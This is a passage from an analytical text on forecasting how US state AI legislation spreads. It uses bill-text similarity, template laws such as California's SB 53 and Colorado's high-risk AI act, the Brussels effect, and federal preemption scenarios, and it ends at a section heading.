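Adoption dates can suggest that one state followed another, but the wording of their laws is more direct evidence. If an Iowa bill repeats forty lines of a California law, its drafter either had the California text or used the same source. A template is any text that later drafters copy or adapt, such as another jurisdiction's law or a model bill that an advocacy group or company writes in the hope that legislators will introduce it. Templates help forecasters because copies become public when a lawmaker introduces them, often months before the first vote.

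### How to compare two bills

The software first removes line numbers and other clutter and splits each bill into sentences. It then scores every sentence in one bill against every sentence in the other. A simple score is:

similarity = 2 × matching words in the same order / total words in both sentences

Suppose a law contains this invented sentence: "An operator shall notify a user that the user is interacting with artificial intelligence." The table scores three sentences from later bills against it.

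| Sentence in a later bill | Matching words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A provider shall notify a user that the user is interacting with artificial intelligence. | 12 | 86% |
| An operator may notify a user that the user is interacting with artificial intelligence. | 13 | 93% |
| Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine. | 1 | 8% |

The highest-scoring sentence replaces "shall" with "may", which turns a duty into an option. The sentence about talking to a machine imposes nearly the same duty as the original but scores almost zero. Someone therefore still has to read the matches, and the method will miss any idea that a drafter has reworded.

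The researcher then sets a similarity threshold. If it is too low, chance resemblances count as copies, and if it is too high, edited copies are missed. In their study of AI bills, Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as a match at a similarity score of 80 per cent. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model bill if it contained matches for at least ten of the model bill's sentences. Their score compares characters instead of words and can match a short sentence to part of a longer one.

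Boilerplate, the standard wording that appears in most bills, produces false matches. Pham and colleagues ignored sentences of fewer than ten words, which removes headings but keeps longer formulas such as "Be it enacted by the Senate and General Assembly of the State". Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, found a more thorough solution. They lined up the most similar passages of two bills with an algorithm that biologists developed for genetic sequences. It adds points for matching words and deducts points for mismatches and gaps. They then adjusted the score for common wording:

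adjusted score = score × (1 − average similarity to a random sample of other matches)

In a hypothetical example, a long procedural passage scores 200 and has an average similarity of 0.6 to other matches, so its adjusted score is 80. A shorter passage about chatbots scores 110 and has an average similarity of 0.1, so its adjusted score is 99 and it ranks higher.

The last step is to order the matches by date, because similarity does not show which text came first. The date must be that of the version containing the shared passage, since a bill introduced in January may gain that passage by amendment in May.

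Linder and colleagues tested their method on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They checked whether it could identify pairs of bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed in the same table of legislation, as 6 per cent of pairs were. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to share a table, but nearly all the pairs that shared a table scored lower. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills contain similar policy, but a low score is only weak evidence that they don't.

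Pairs of states linked in the network that Desmarais and colleagues inferred from adoption dates also had about 46 per cent more text in common than unlinked pairs. The network and the text comparison use different data, so their agreement is a reason to trust both a little more. Linder and colleagues also found that Republican legislators' bills resemble those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resemble each other. Searching for copied text may therefore give earlier warning of laws in Republican states than in Democratic ones.

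### Matches with three model AI bills

Pham and colleagues compared their 1,804 AI bills with three model bills. Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote one. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote another, and the third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses.

| Model bill | Public since | Matches, 2023 | Matches, 2024 | Matches, 2025 to mid-April |
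|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | Early 2024, through press reports | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

There were 25 matches in all, so at most 1.4 per cent of the bills closely resembled one of the models. Five of the twelve matches with the Lawyers' Committee model were in Congress. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, followed the model almost sentence by sentence but left out its part on data security. The four ALEC matches came from Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, none of which had a bill resembling either of the other models.

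Some of these bills may predate the models they match. Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee text, but the organisation published it only in December of that year. Unless legislators introduced or amended those bills later, the Committee probably borrowed from them or drew on the same older source. The two ALEC matches from 2024 raise the same doubt, because most legislatures had finished their sessions by August. Counting such bills as copies would lead a forecaster to overestimate the models' influence.

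The method also missed Connecticut's SB 2, one of six state bills that The Record, a news site, linked to Workday's text in 2024. That bill fell below the ten-sentence threshold, while an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not listed met it. Pham and colleagues also trimmed 245 bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around their AI keywords, which kept 23 per cent of the text on average, so the method would have missed copied passages elsewhere in those bills.

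Legislators may often copy each other despite the small number of matches, because the study compared each bill with only three models, a total of 5,412 comparisons. Comparing every bill with every other would take about 1.6 million comparisons and would show copying that started with another state's bill.

In her dissertation, Kim compared state AI bills in this way. She found legislators reintroducing their own state's bills in later sessions, duplicate bills within one session, similar language across states, and limited reuse between states in later sessions. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a summary for a 2026 conference, reports that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions, while repetition within a state is common.

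Definitions are natural to copy because companies that operate in several states want "artificial intelligence" to mean the same in each. But two bills can share a definition and impose different duties, so shared definitions are weak evidence that a policy is spreading. Duplicate bills within a state also inflate the count. If New York's Senate and Assembly each have a copy of the same proposal, a tracker may count two chances of passage instead of one.

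### Frontier developer laws in California, New York and Illinois

The clearest recent case of a template spreading between states is a set of laws on developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about three months later, and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, almost seven months after New York. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws, which all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

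| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that defines a frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
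| Main addition to the template | – | New state oversight office | Annual independent audits |

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that New York copied much of California's SB 53 word for word. The shared text includes most of the legislative findings and the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and foundation model. Both laws apply their strictest rules to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York left out SB 53's whistleblower protections, probably because existing state law may already provide them.

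Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring its predecessors in California (SB 53) and New York. The Illinois whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. All three laws let a developer meet some state requirements by complying with an equivalent federal standard, under a clause that New York took from SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that the clause covers only incident reports in California and New York, while Illinois extended it to frameworks and audits.

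The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in July 2025 that New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, while California senator Scott Wiener was only then proposing to amend SB 53 to require more transparency. New York therefore does not seem to have decided to act because California had, although the signing dates suggest it did. New York's bill was also stricter at that point, and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably saw California's approach as less likely to provoke industry opposition.

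California's law therefore shaped the content of New York's law but cannot explain why the legislature passed it. Copied text alone does not establish a peer effect. But the template may have made Hochul more likely to sign by giving her a version that companies would tolerate, and without her signature the law would not have been adopted.

Outside audit requirements passed two state legislatures before Illinois enacted one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that included annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York first passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act but removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Illinois then enacted one despite strong lobbying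 by technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. In a dataset of signed laws, the requirement would appear to have originated in Illinois.

The idea may now be returning to California. In November 2026 Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards and a power to shut AI systems down in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Illinois's example may have helped, but Californian legislators had the idea two years earlier, in SB 1047.

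The same advocates may also have worked on all three laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the laws as an apparently coordinated set. If the same advocates were involved, the three adoptions are partly one event, and the best predictor of a fourth may be where those advocates go next. Companies can also work on laws in several states. NPR reported in 2026 that Google was helping to draft chatbot laws around the country.

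### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Many legislators used Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, as a template, but few passed their bills. The law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems, which help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Its text closely followed Connecticut's SB 2, which passed the state Senate in 2024 but died in the House. A template can therefore spread from a bill that never became law, and a dataset limited to enacted laws would omit this link.

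Legislators introduced many similar bills. Pham and colleagues grouped their sample by subject and found 319 bills on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, introduced in Congress and 37 states (counting Washington, D.C.). The group is broader than Colorado's law, but one of its two main subjects has "risk", "high", "deployer", "developer" and "consumer" among its most typical words. Examples came from Georgia, Maryland and Vermont. None of Colorado's bills closely matched any of the three model bills, so even careful monitoring of those models would have missed the first broad law of this kind.

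Most of the Colorado-style bills failed. Virginia came closest, with a bill that its legislature passed in early 2025 and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed. The hazard over 2024 and 2025 was one adoption in 95 state-years, or about 1 per cent a year, if Colorado is counted as the only adopter and the four states without a regular session in 2024 are left out for that year. The hazard for companion chatbot laws was about 13 per cent over 2025 and 2026.

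The main reason is probably the breadth of Colorado's law. The strictest duties in the frontier laws fall on a handful of very large companies, while Colorado's fell on ordinary employers, banks and landlords as well as AI developers. Many local businesses in other states therefore had a reason to oppose copying it. Colorado's duty also concerned results rather than disclosure. Akerman, a law firm, contrasts the Illinois law, which leaves the public to judge what companies disclose, with Colorado's attempt to tell developers what their models should do. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, lawmakers had already begun in 2025 to move from sweeping frameworks to narrower rules centred on transparency.

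The template became less attractive because Colorado's own leaders had doubts about it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with public reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, and Brennen reports that they cut it back in 2026. Its original duties never took effect, so officials elsewhere had no evidence on whether the law reduced discrimination. They could still learn from the trouble it had caused its supporters, but those lessons were mostly about politics.

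These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict the same outcome. Federal hostility to the law was another deterrent, but it came late. Virginia's veto and Colorado's postponement both came before the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws. If the leading state postpones or partly repeals its own law, that should lower the hazard for every state considering a copy. With only one case, the size of that reduction is a matter of judgment, but halving the hazard would be a reasonable start.

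### Public registers of government AI

Templates for AI use are harder to trace across countries because the texts are in different languages and often aren't laws. Public AI registers, which list the AI systems a government uses, are a good test case because each has a fixed set of fields. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, and national registers followed. By one Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) count, 35 of 36 countries surveyed used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory register and ten a voluntary one.

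Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared registers by their fields instead of their wording. They reduced the forms to 23 possible fields, such as the responsible organisation or the legal basis, and recorded which ones each register included. They calculated the similarity of two registers as the number of fields in both divided by the number in either. For example, a register with fields A, B, C and D and another with C, D and E share two of five fields, so their similarity is 0.4.

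Across 120 pairs of registers, similarity averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.85, with Chile's and Colombia's the most alike. If governments had been copying a current model, registers launched at about the same time should be more similar. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.540, compared with 0.504 for pairs further apart. When Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the launch dates, about 18 per cent of shuffles produced a gap at least that large, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also found no clear regional groups.

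That is evidence against a single global template, but weaker than it looks. A register launched in 2025 might copy one from 2020, and the test would count that pair as evidence against copying. Differences in the size of the forms also limit the score. The US inventory has 21 of the 23 fields and Argentina's has five, so the two would score only 5/21, or 0.24, even if Argentina had taken all five from the United States.

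The shared fields are weak evidence of copying. Every register names the system and the responsible organisation, but almost any register would need to. Rare fields would be better evidence, just as unusual wording is better evidence than boilerplate. Only the US register has a field for how to appeal against a decision, and only the Dutch and US registers have one for risks. If new registers start to include an appeals field, a forecaster should check whether their designers consulted American officials or used the American form.

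A forecast of how many countries will have a register can therefore assume that the idea spreads, even though the design does not. Forecasting what the registers will contain is much harder. Das and Guha's results suggest that a country's existing administrative arrangements shape its register at least as much as any foreign model does.

### The case for and against a Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU. Companies may apply EU rules to all their customers because maintaining two versions of a product costs more, or other governments may write similar rules into their own law. Only the second is policy adoption, but the first can lead to it because companies that already comply have less reason to oppose a similar domestic law.

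The main argument for expecting a Brussels effect in AI is that many countries rewrote their privacy laws along similar lines after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI with extra duties, and Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024. Colorado's act used the EU's term "high-risk" for much the same kinds of decision.

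For frontier models, the dates and numbers fit the theory less well. China issued its rules on generative AI services in August 2023, before the EU had finished its Act. They require providers to register certain models and pass a security assessment before release, and to uphold "core socialist values", a requirement that did not come from the EU. The three American state laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations. That threshold appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, while the EU's is ten times lower, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out.

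Two laws can have different numbers even when one copies parts of the other. New York copied California's definitions almost word for word but set a different deadline for incident reports. Still, a shared number that came from Washington is a reason to look for the template there before looking in Europe.

The EU's rules may also resemble those of other governments because they all draw on the practices of the companies they regulate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese policy with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with the Californian and New York laws. It describes a growing consensus on frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to certain protections if its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Leading AI companies were already using such policies voluntarily.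 If the EU, California and New York each turned this industry practice into law, their rules would look alike without any of them copying another. Zhang and colleagues describe other jurisdictions as reaching similar conclusions independently.

The EU also weakened its own example in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Colorado's experience suggests that other jurisdictions are less likely to follow a leader that hesitates, though countries that want access to the EU market may have to consider the rules regardless of when they take effect.

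On balance, the evidence supports a modest Brussels effect on risk-based laws and very little on frontier rules. A forecaster of national AI laws could test this by adding each country's share of trade with the EU as a predictor and checking whether it still matters after accounting for income and existing privacy law. EU candidate countries belong in a separate group because joining would require them to apply the Act.

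### Using templates in a forecast

The simplest way to forecast from a template is to multiply the number of states where lawmakers have introduced a copy by the rate at which such bills pass. The Future of Privacy Forum's count for 2025 implies that about 10 per cent of bills placing duties on private companies became law. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a database in which 219 AI bills, or 21 per cent of those active that year, became law. The higher rate includes bills that pass easily, such as those creating study committees, so the lower rate is a better starting point for a law that companies may oppose. It is probably a little too low, because some bills from 2025 could still pass in 2026.

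In *With the RAISE Act*, Phillips-Robins and Singer named Michigan and Utah as states with frontier AI bills that overlapped with SB 53, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Michigan and Massachusetts. Utah's session ended in March 2026 without a law, and two-year sessions are ending in the other two states. Kim found that legislators often reintroduce their bills, so at least some are likely to return in 2027. If all three do, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming law, the expected number of new laws is 0.3 and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. At 21 per cent each, the chance of at least one would be 51 per cent.

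A list of known copies will also miss some adopters. In February 2026, Phillips-Robins and Singer mentioned Michigan and Utah, but the next state to sign a frontier law was Illinois. The forecaster should add a small hazard for states that are not on the list. Of the 44 states that could have adopted in 2026, one did, a rate of 2.3 per cent. Applying that rate to the 44 unlisted states at risk in 2027 adds one expected law, more than three times as much as the three known bills add. One year of data is weak support for that rate, but leaving it out would assume that no unlisted state can adopt.

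Enough states have adopted companion chatbot laws to calculate a rate per state. Ten states adopted one in 2026. If New York and California, which already had laws, were among the 37 states with chatbot bills that year, then 35 states without a law considered a bill, and 29 per cent of them adopted one. This rate needs no correction for duplicate bills, because each state counts once. The table applies it to the 38 states still without a law at the start of 2027.

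| States with a chatbot bill in 2027 | Expected new laws |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 8.6 |
| 36 | 10.3 |

Thirty states would be about the same proportion as in 2026, so that row reproduces the constant-hazard forecast of eight or nine. By March the deadline for new bills will have passed in many legislatures, and the forecaster can replace the assumed thirty with the real number. A bill that only asks for a study should not count.

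The next refinement is to find out whether copies pass more often than original bills. NPR traced four laws largely to California's SB 243, but calculating a pass rate also requires the number of copies that failed. Four laws would be a pass rate of 50 per cent if eight states had considered a copy, but only 16 per cent if 25 had. A forecaster could settle this by comparing the roughly 126 chatbot bills of 2026 with SB 243, using the steps described above, and then reading the closest matches. The comparison should include every amended version, since New York's frontier law came to resemble California's only after New York's legislature had passed it.

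If copies do pass more often, the forecaster can add a yes-or-no predictor for whether a state has a live copy to the event history model. The predictor's value is unknown until the session starts, so a forecast made in December has to use the chance that a copy will appear. Kim's results suggest that this chance is much higher in states that had a copy the year before.

Copies of one template also tend to succeed or fail together, as Colorado's did. Suppose 30 states consider copies of a bill and each has a 15 per cent chance of passing it. If their decisions are independent, the total will probably be between one and eight. If instead the template is equally likely to be weak, with a 5 per cent chance in every state, or strong, with a 25 per cent chance, the average is still 4.5 laws, but the plausible range runs from none to about a dozen. Simulations should therefore draw the template's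 passage rate first and then each state's decision. Otherwise they will underestimate the chance of both a collapse like that of Colorado's template and a year like 2026 for chatbot laws.

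## Allowing for mandates and overrides from higher levels of government

Simulations of copied bills still treat each legislature as free to decide. Congress, the president and the federal courts can remove that freedom, or make one choice much more expensive, for all fifty states at once. A model fitted to years when states acted freely has no data on how they respond to such federal action.

The effect on the hazard depends on the kind of pressure. A mandate pushes it towards 100 per cent as a deadline approaches. In 1984 Congress told states they would lose part of their federal highway money unless they set the drinking age at 21, and every state had complied by 1988. But deadlines can slip, as with the REAL ID Act of 2005, which set a 2008 deadline for secure driving licences that airports began enforcing only in May 2025. A grant raises the hazard without forcing anyone, as federal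 Medicaid money did. Preemption cuts the hazard to zero for the laws it covers. The effect of a threat depends on whether lawmakers believe it.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" ones.

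States on that list would lose access to their share of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet connections, beyond what they need for building networks. That excess totalled more than $22 billion across the states by April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI notes that the order also requires every federal agency to check whether it can withhold other discretionary grants.

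Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists child safety and state governments' own purchase and use of AI among the order's exceptions. These exceptions apply to the national standard that the order proposes and do not expressly limit the lawsuits or the funding threat. Still, the White House has said that it won't target state laws that protect children, a category that should include most companion chatbot laws.

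### What the administration has done since

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on high-risk AI. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from mid-June, was therefore out of date when it reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law. It also reported no sign that the White House had withheld money.

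The department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity. A win on that argument would have had little bearing on chatbot laws. No court ruled on the argument before Colorado replaced the law on 14 May. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, although Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

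In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a judge was considering whether to block the ban. The case is a reason not to assume the administration will leave every law against harmful content alone.

There is still no evidence that the administration has withheld money because of an AI law. In early September, $21 billion of broadband money remained (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to hear how they could spend all of it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Because every state is waiting, the delay has not yet penalised those with AI laws in particular.

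### Whether the threat worked

The Associated Press story also quotes the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director, who said that lawmakers had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. This is weak evidence that the threat failed, because a single lawmaker can easily introduce a bill, and the count includes bills later withdrawn under pressure. By Brennen's count, the number of states that had passed an AI law by 1 July fell from 39 to 29. Four legislatures had no regular session in 2026, which explains a drop of at most four. The rest may be due to short sessions and the elections, or to the order.

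Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reports that two Louisiana lawmakers gave way, both citing the broadband money. A Democratic senator dropped a bill on insurers' use of AI, and a Republican representative withdrew two more, on musicians' likenesses and on employers' use of automation. The article says that the administration has halted regulation in at least two states, but its other example is a 2025 California bill on cheap internet plans, not AI. In Missouri, where $900 million was at risk, some lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill.

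Louisiana lawmakers withdrew their bills even though the funding threat was legally weak. The order bars states from the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and Lawfare traces its claimed authority to provisions on approving states' broadband plans and how they may use the funds. No court had tested that claim when the lawmakers withdrew the bills.

Comparing laws that the order's exceptions cover with laws that they don't gives a rough test.

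| Kind of law | Within the exceptions? | States adopting in 2025 | States adopting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Mostly | 2 | 10 |
| Frontier developers | No | 2 | 1 |
| Colorado-style law on high-risk AI | No | 0 | 0 |

An effective threat would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Lawsuits over harm to children were pushing chatbot laws forward anyway, and Colorado's template was failing months before the order. Illinois passed its frontier law almost unanimously despite the order, and New York adopted one of the two frontier laws of 2025 about a week after the order.

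The order applied to every state on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. But states differ in how much broadband money they could lose, so those with a lot at stake can be compared with those with little. Suppose the pass rate of bills outside the exceptions fell from 10 to 6 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 9 per cent in the second. The extra fall of three percentage points would be an estimate of the threat's effect, and a more credible one if child safety bills showed no such gap. Until someone runs this test, a forecaster could reasonably, as a matter of judgment, lower the hazard by about a fifth for laws outside the exceptions and leave it unchanged for chatbot laws.

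### Preemption in Congress

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, but a federal statute can. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how models are used. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

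The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave protections for minors and rules on state procurement in place. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one.

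After the November elections, the bill's future depends on a Democratic House and a Republican president. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. House Democrats are unlikely to pass a broad ban on state AI laws, and the president is unlikely to sign a strict federal minimum standard. Preemption is most likely to come through a narrow compromise on frontier models, which would probably leave state chatbot laws in place.

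The existing frontier laws may also survive a federal statute that doesn't mention preemption. Morrison Foerster argues that courts are less likely to find a conflict because these laws include clauses accepting equivalent federal standards.

### Directives on AI use

Pressure from above works differently on AI use inside government, because an administration can give its own agencies direct orders. A 2020 executive order required agencies to inventory their AI use cases every year. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer and gave large agencies 180 days to publish an AI strategy. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for requiring agencies, as far as practicable, to give access to frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit from them.

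Agencies were quicker to file the required lists than to complete them. When the GAO checked in 2023, only five of twenty agencies' lists had complete information.

Britain had a slower start with a similar rule. In February 2024 the government required central departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records. The National Audit Office had found that 37 per cent of 87 public bodies, about 32 of them, were already using AI in 2023. Nobody knows how many tools the rule covered, so the compliance rate can't be calculated, but these figures show that a forecast of full compliance in the first year would have been badly wrong.

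The push to give federal employees chatbots seems to have worked faster. Most of the largest agencies deployed chatbots widely in 2025. But OpenAI also offered agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for one dollar that August, so forecasters can't separate the effect of the orders from the effect of the price. If later contracts cost much more, some agencies may cut their licences, so a forecast should allow for chatbot use to fall as well as rise.

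### Adding past cases to the hazard model

Where similar grants or mandates have happened before, a forecaster can add a time-varying predictor, a column whose value changes from year to year:

log(h / (1 − h)) = baseline + effects of the state's characteristics + γD

D is 1 in a year when the grant or mandate is in force and 0 otherwise. The coefficient γ is the effect of the grant or mandate on the log odds of adoption. If past grants tripled the odds, γ is 1.1, and a hazard of 23 per cent rises to 47 per cent.

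Estimating γ from one policy is difficult. Medicaid's money reached every state at once, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that happened that year. Pooled data help because they include policies with and without federal grants. The forecaster can also replace the 1 with the money at stake per resident, which differs between states. The column should also allow for late enforcement, since a value of 1 from 2008 onwards would wrongly treat the driving licence mandate as enforced from that year.

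Preemption needs different treatment. If no state can adopt while preemption is in force, the estimate of γ would head towards minus infinity, which is the separation problem again. A simpler approach is to remove preempted states from the risk set, as with legislatures that are not in session. A separate column can mark the months between the announcement and the start of preemption, when lawmakers may rush to adopt rules, as North Carolina's localities did before the smoking law took effect.

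### Weighting scenarios where there are no past cases

No federal statute has ever broadly preempted state AI laws, so forecasters have to use judgment to estimate the chance that one will. They run the model once for each scenario and weight the results by the stated probabilities.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Congress preempts companion chatbot laws, which would cut the hazard of adoption to zero. Without preemption, the constant-hazard forecast is 8.6 new adopters in 2027, for a total of 20.6 states. If preemption starts on 1 January, the total stays at 12. The weighted forecast is 0.8 × 20.6 + 0.2 × 12 = 18.9 states.

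Governors had signed nine of the ten chatbot laws of 2026 by June, so preemption that begins in July would come too late to stop most of a year's adoptions. The table assumes the same seasonal pattern in 2027 and leaves out the four legislatures without a regular session in 2028.

| Scenario | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| Preemption from 1 January 2027 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
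| Preemption from 1 July 2027 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 20% chance, from January | 18.9 | 23.7 |
| 20% chance, from July | 20.5 | 25.2 |

A new Congress first meets in January 2027, so preemption is more realistic in July than in January, and even July would be fast. A 20 per cent chance of preemption in July hardly changes the 2027 forecast but lowers the 2028 forecast by more than one state.

The weighted average also doesn't show how the possible totals are distributed. If any preemption would come in January, there is a 20 per cent chance of exactly 12 states and an 80 per cent chance of a total that will usually fall between 17 and 25. Allowing for preemption lowers the chance of reaching at least 20 states from 66 to 53 per cent. These ranges are too narrow because they assume that the hazard is known and that states decide independently. As with a shared template, a simulation should draw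 the federal scenario once per run and apply it to every state.

For chatbot laws, 20 per cent is almost certainly too high. The December order, the White House's later statements and the FRONTIER Act all make exceptions for protecting children, so a few per cent by the end of 2027 is more reasonable. The 20 per cent figure suits frontier laws better, but forecasts for those laws need a third scenario, because a federal floor would still allow stricter state laws. If a forecaster gives 70 per cent to no statute, 10 per cent to a complete ban on such laws and 20 per cent to a floor that halves the hazard, the average hazard is 80 per cent of its usual level (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5).

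The forecast must also specify whether it counts laws that governors have signed or laws in force. Federal preemption would not change the number signed, which would stay at 12 or more, but the number in force could fall to zero on the day a federal statute takes effect. The number in force matters more to a chatbot company.

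## Turning the model into a dated forecast and scoring it

The event history model, the peer measures and the federal scenarios can now produce probabilities with dates. But the chatbot part of the model is based on twelve adoptions, so the forecaster first needs to know how much estimates from so few cases tend to change.

### How far early data can be trusted

Mallinson and Jansa studied this with policies whose spread was nearly complete, the 83 in the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion (SPID) database that began spreading in 1964 or later and reached at least 42 states. For each policy, they fitted a logit model to only the early years, then repeatedly added the next year in which a state adopted and refitted the model until the record ended. For lotteries, the first model covered 1964 to 1973 and five adopters, the next added Maine in 1974, and the last extended through 2013. Every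 model used the same predictors, including population, income, divided government, the share of bordering states that had adopted, and the state's ideological distance from past adopters.

The coefficient on bordering states changed substantially until about twenty states had adopted, then mostly levelled off. In five of the earliest models it was close to −100, which would mean a neighbour's adoption makes a state's own adoption practically impossible. Such values are artifacts of the separation problem.

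Statistical significance was less stable than the coefficients. The neighbour effect was significant (p < 0.05) in at least one model for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those it soon lost significance.

| Policy | When the neighbour effect was significant |
|---|---|
| State lotteries | In every model after the first |
| Tougher penalties for shoplifting | In the second model only; the p-value later passed 0.9 |
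| Protections for victims of sex crimes | Not at 30 adopters, then yes, not at 40, yes again at 48 |

The coefficients on ideology were steadier, but their significance was just as erratic. For anti-hazing laws, ideology was significant only when there were 16 to 19 adopters. Cox models gave very similar results.

Chance probably explains some of the 22, because each policy went through many tests. The models were also deliberately generic, with no subject-specific predictors, so a better model's estimates might settle sooner. The sample contains only successes, so we can't tell from it how estimates behave for a policy that stalls at fifteen states.

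Mallinson and Jansa report that the early studies they peer review sometimes have only 8 to 12 adoptions, and the chatbot laws are at the top of that range. They still think such studies are worth doing, and they name AI policy as a subject researchers should follow throughout its spread. They ask researchers to state how far a policy has spread and not to generalize from a single unfinished case. They set no minimum number of adopters, and they warn that studying only policies that have finished spreading would worsen the literature's bias towards successes. A forecaster has even less reason to wait, because a forecast is most useful while few states have acted.

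### Borrowing strength from past policies

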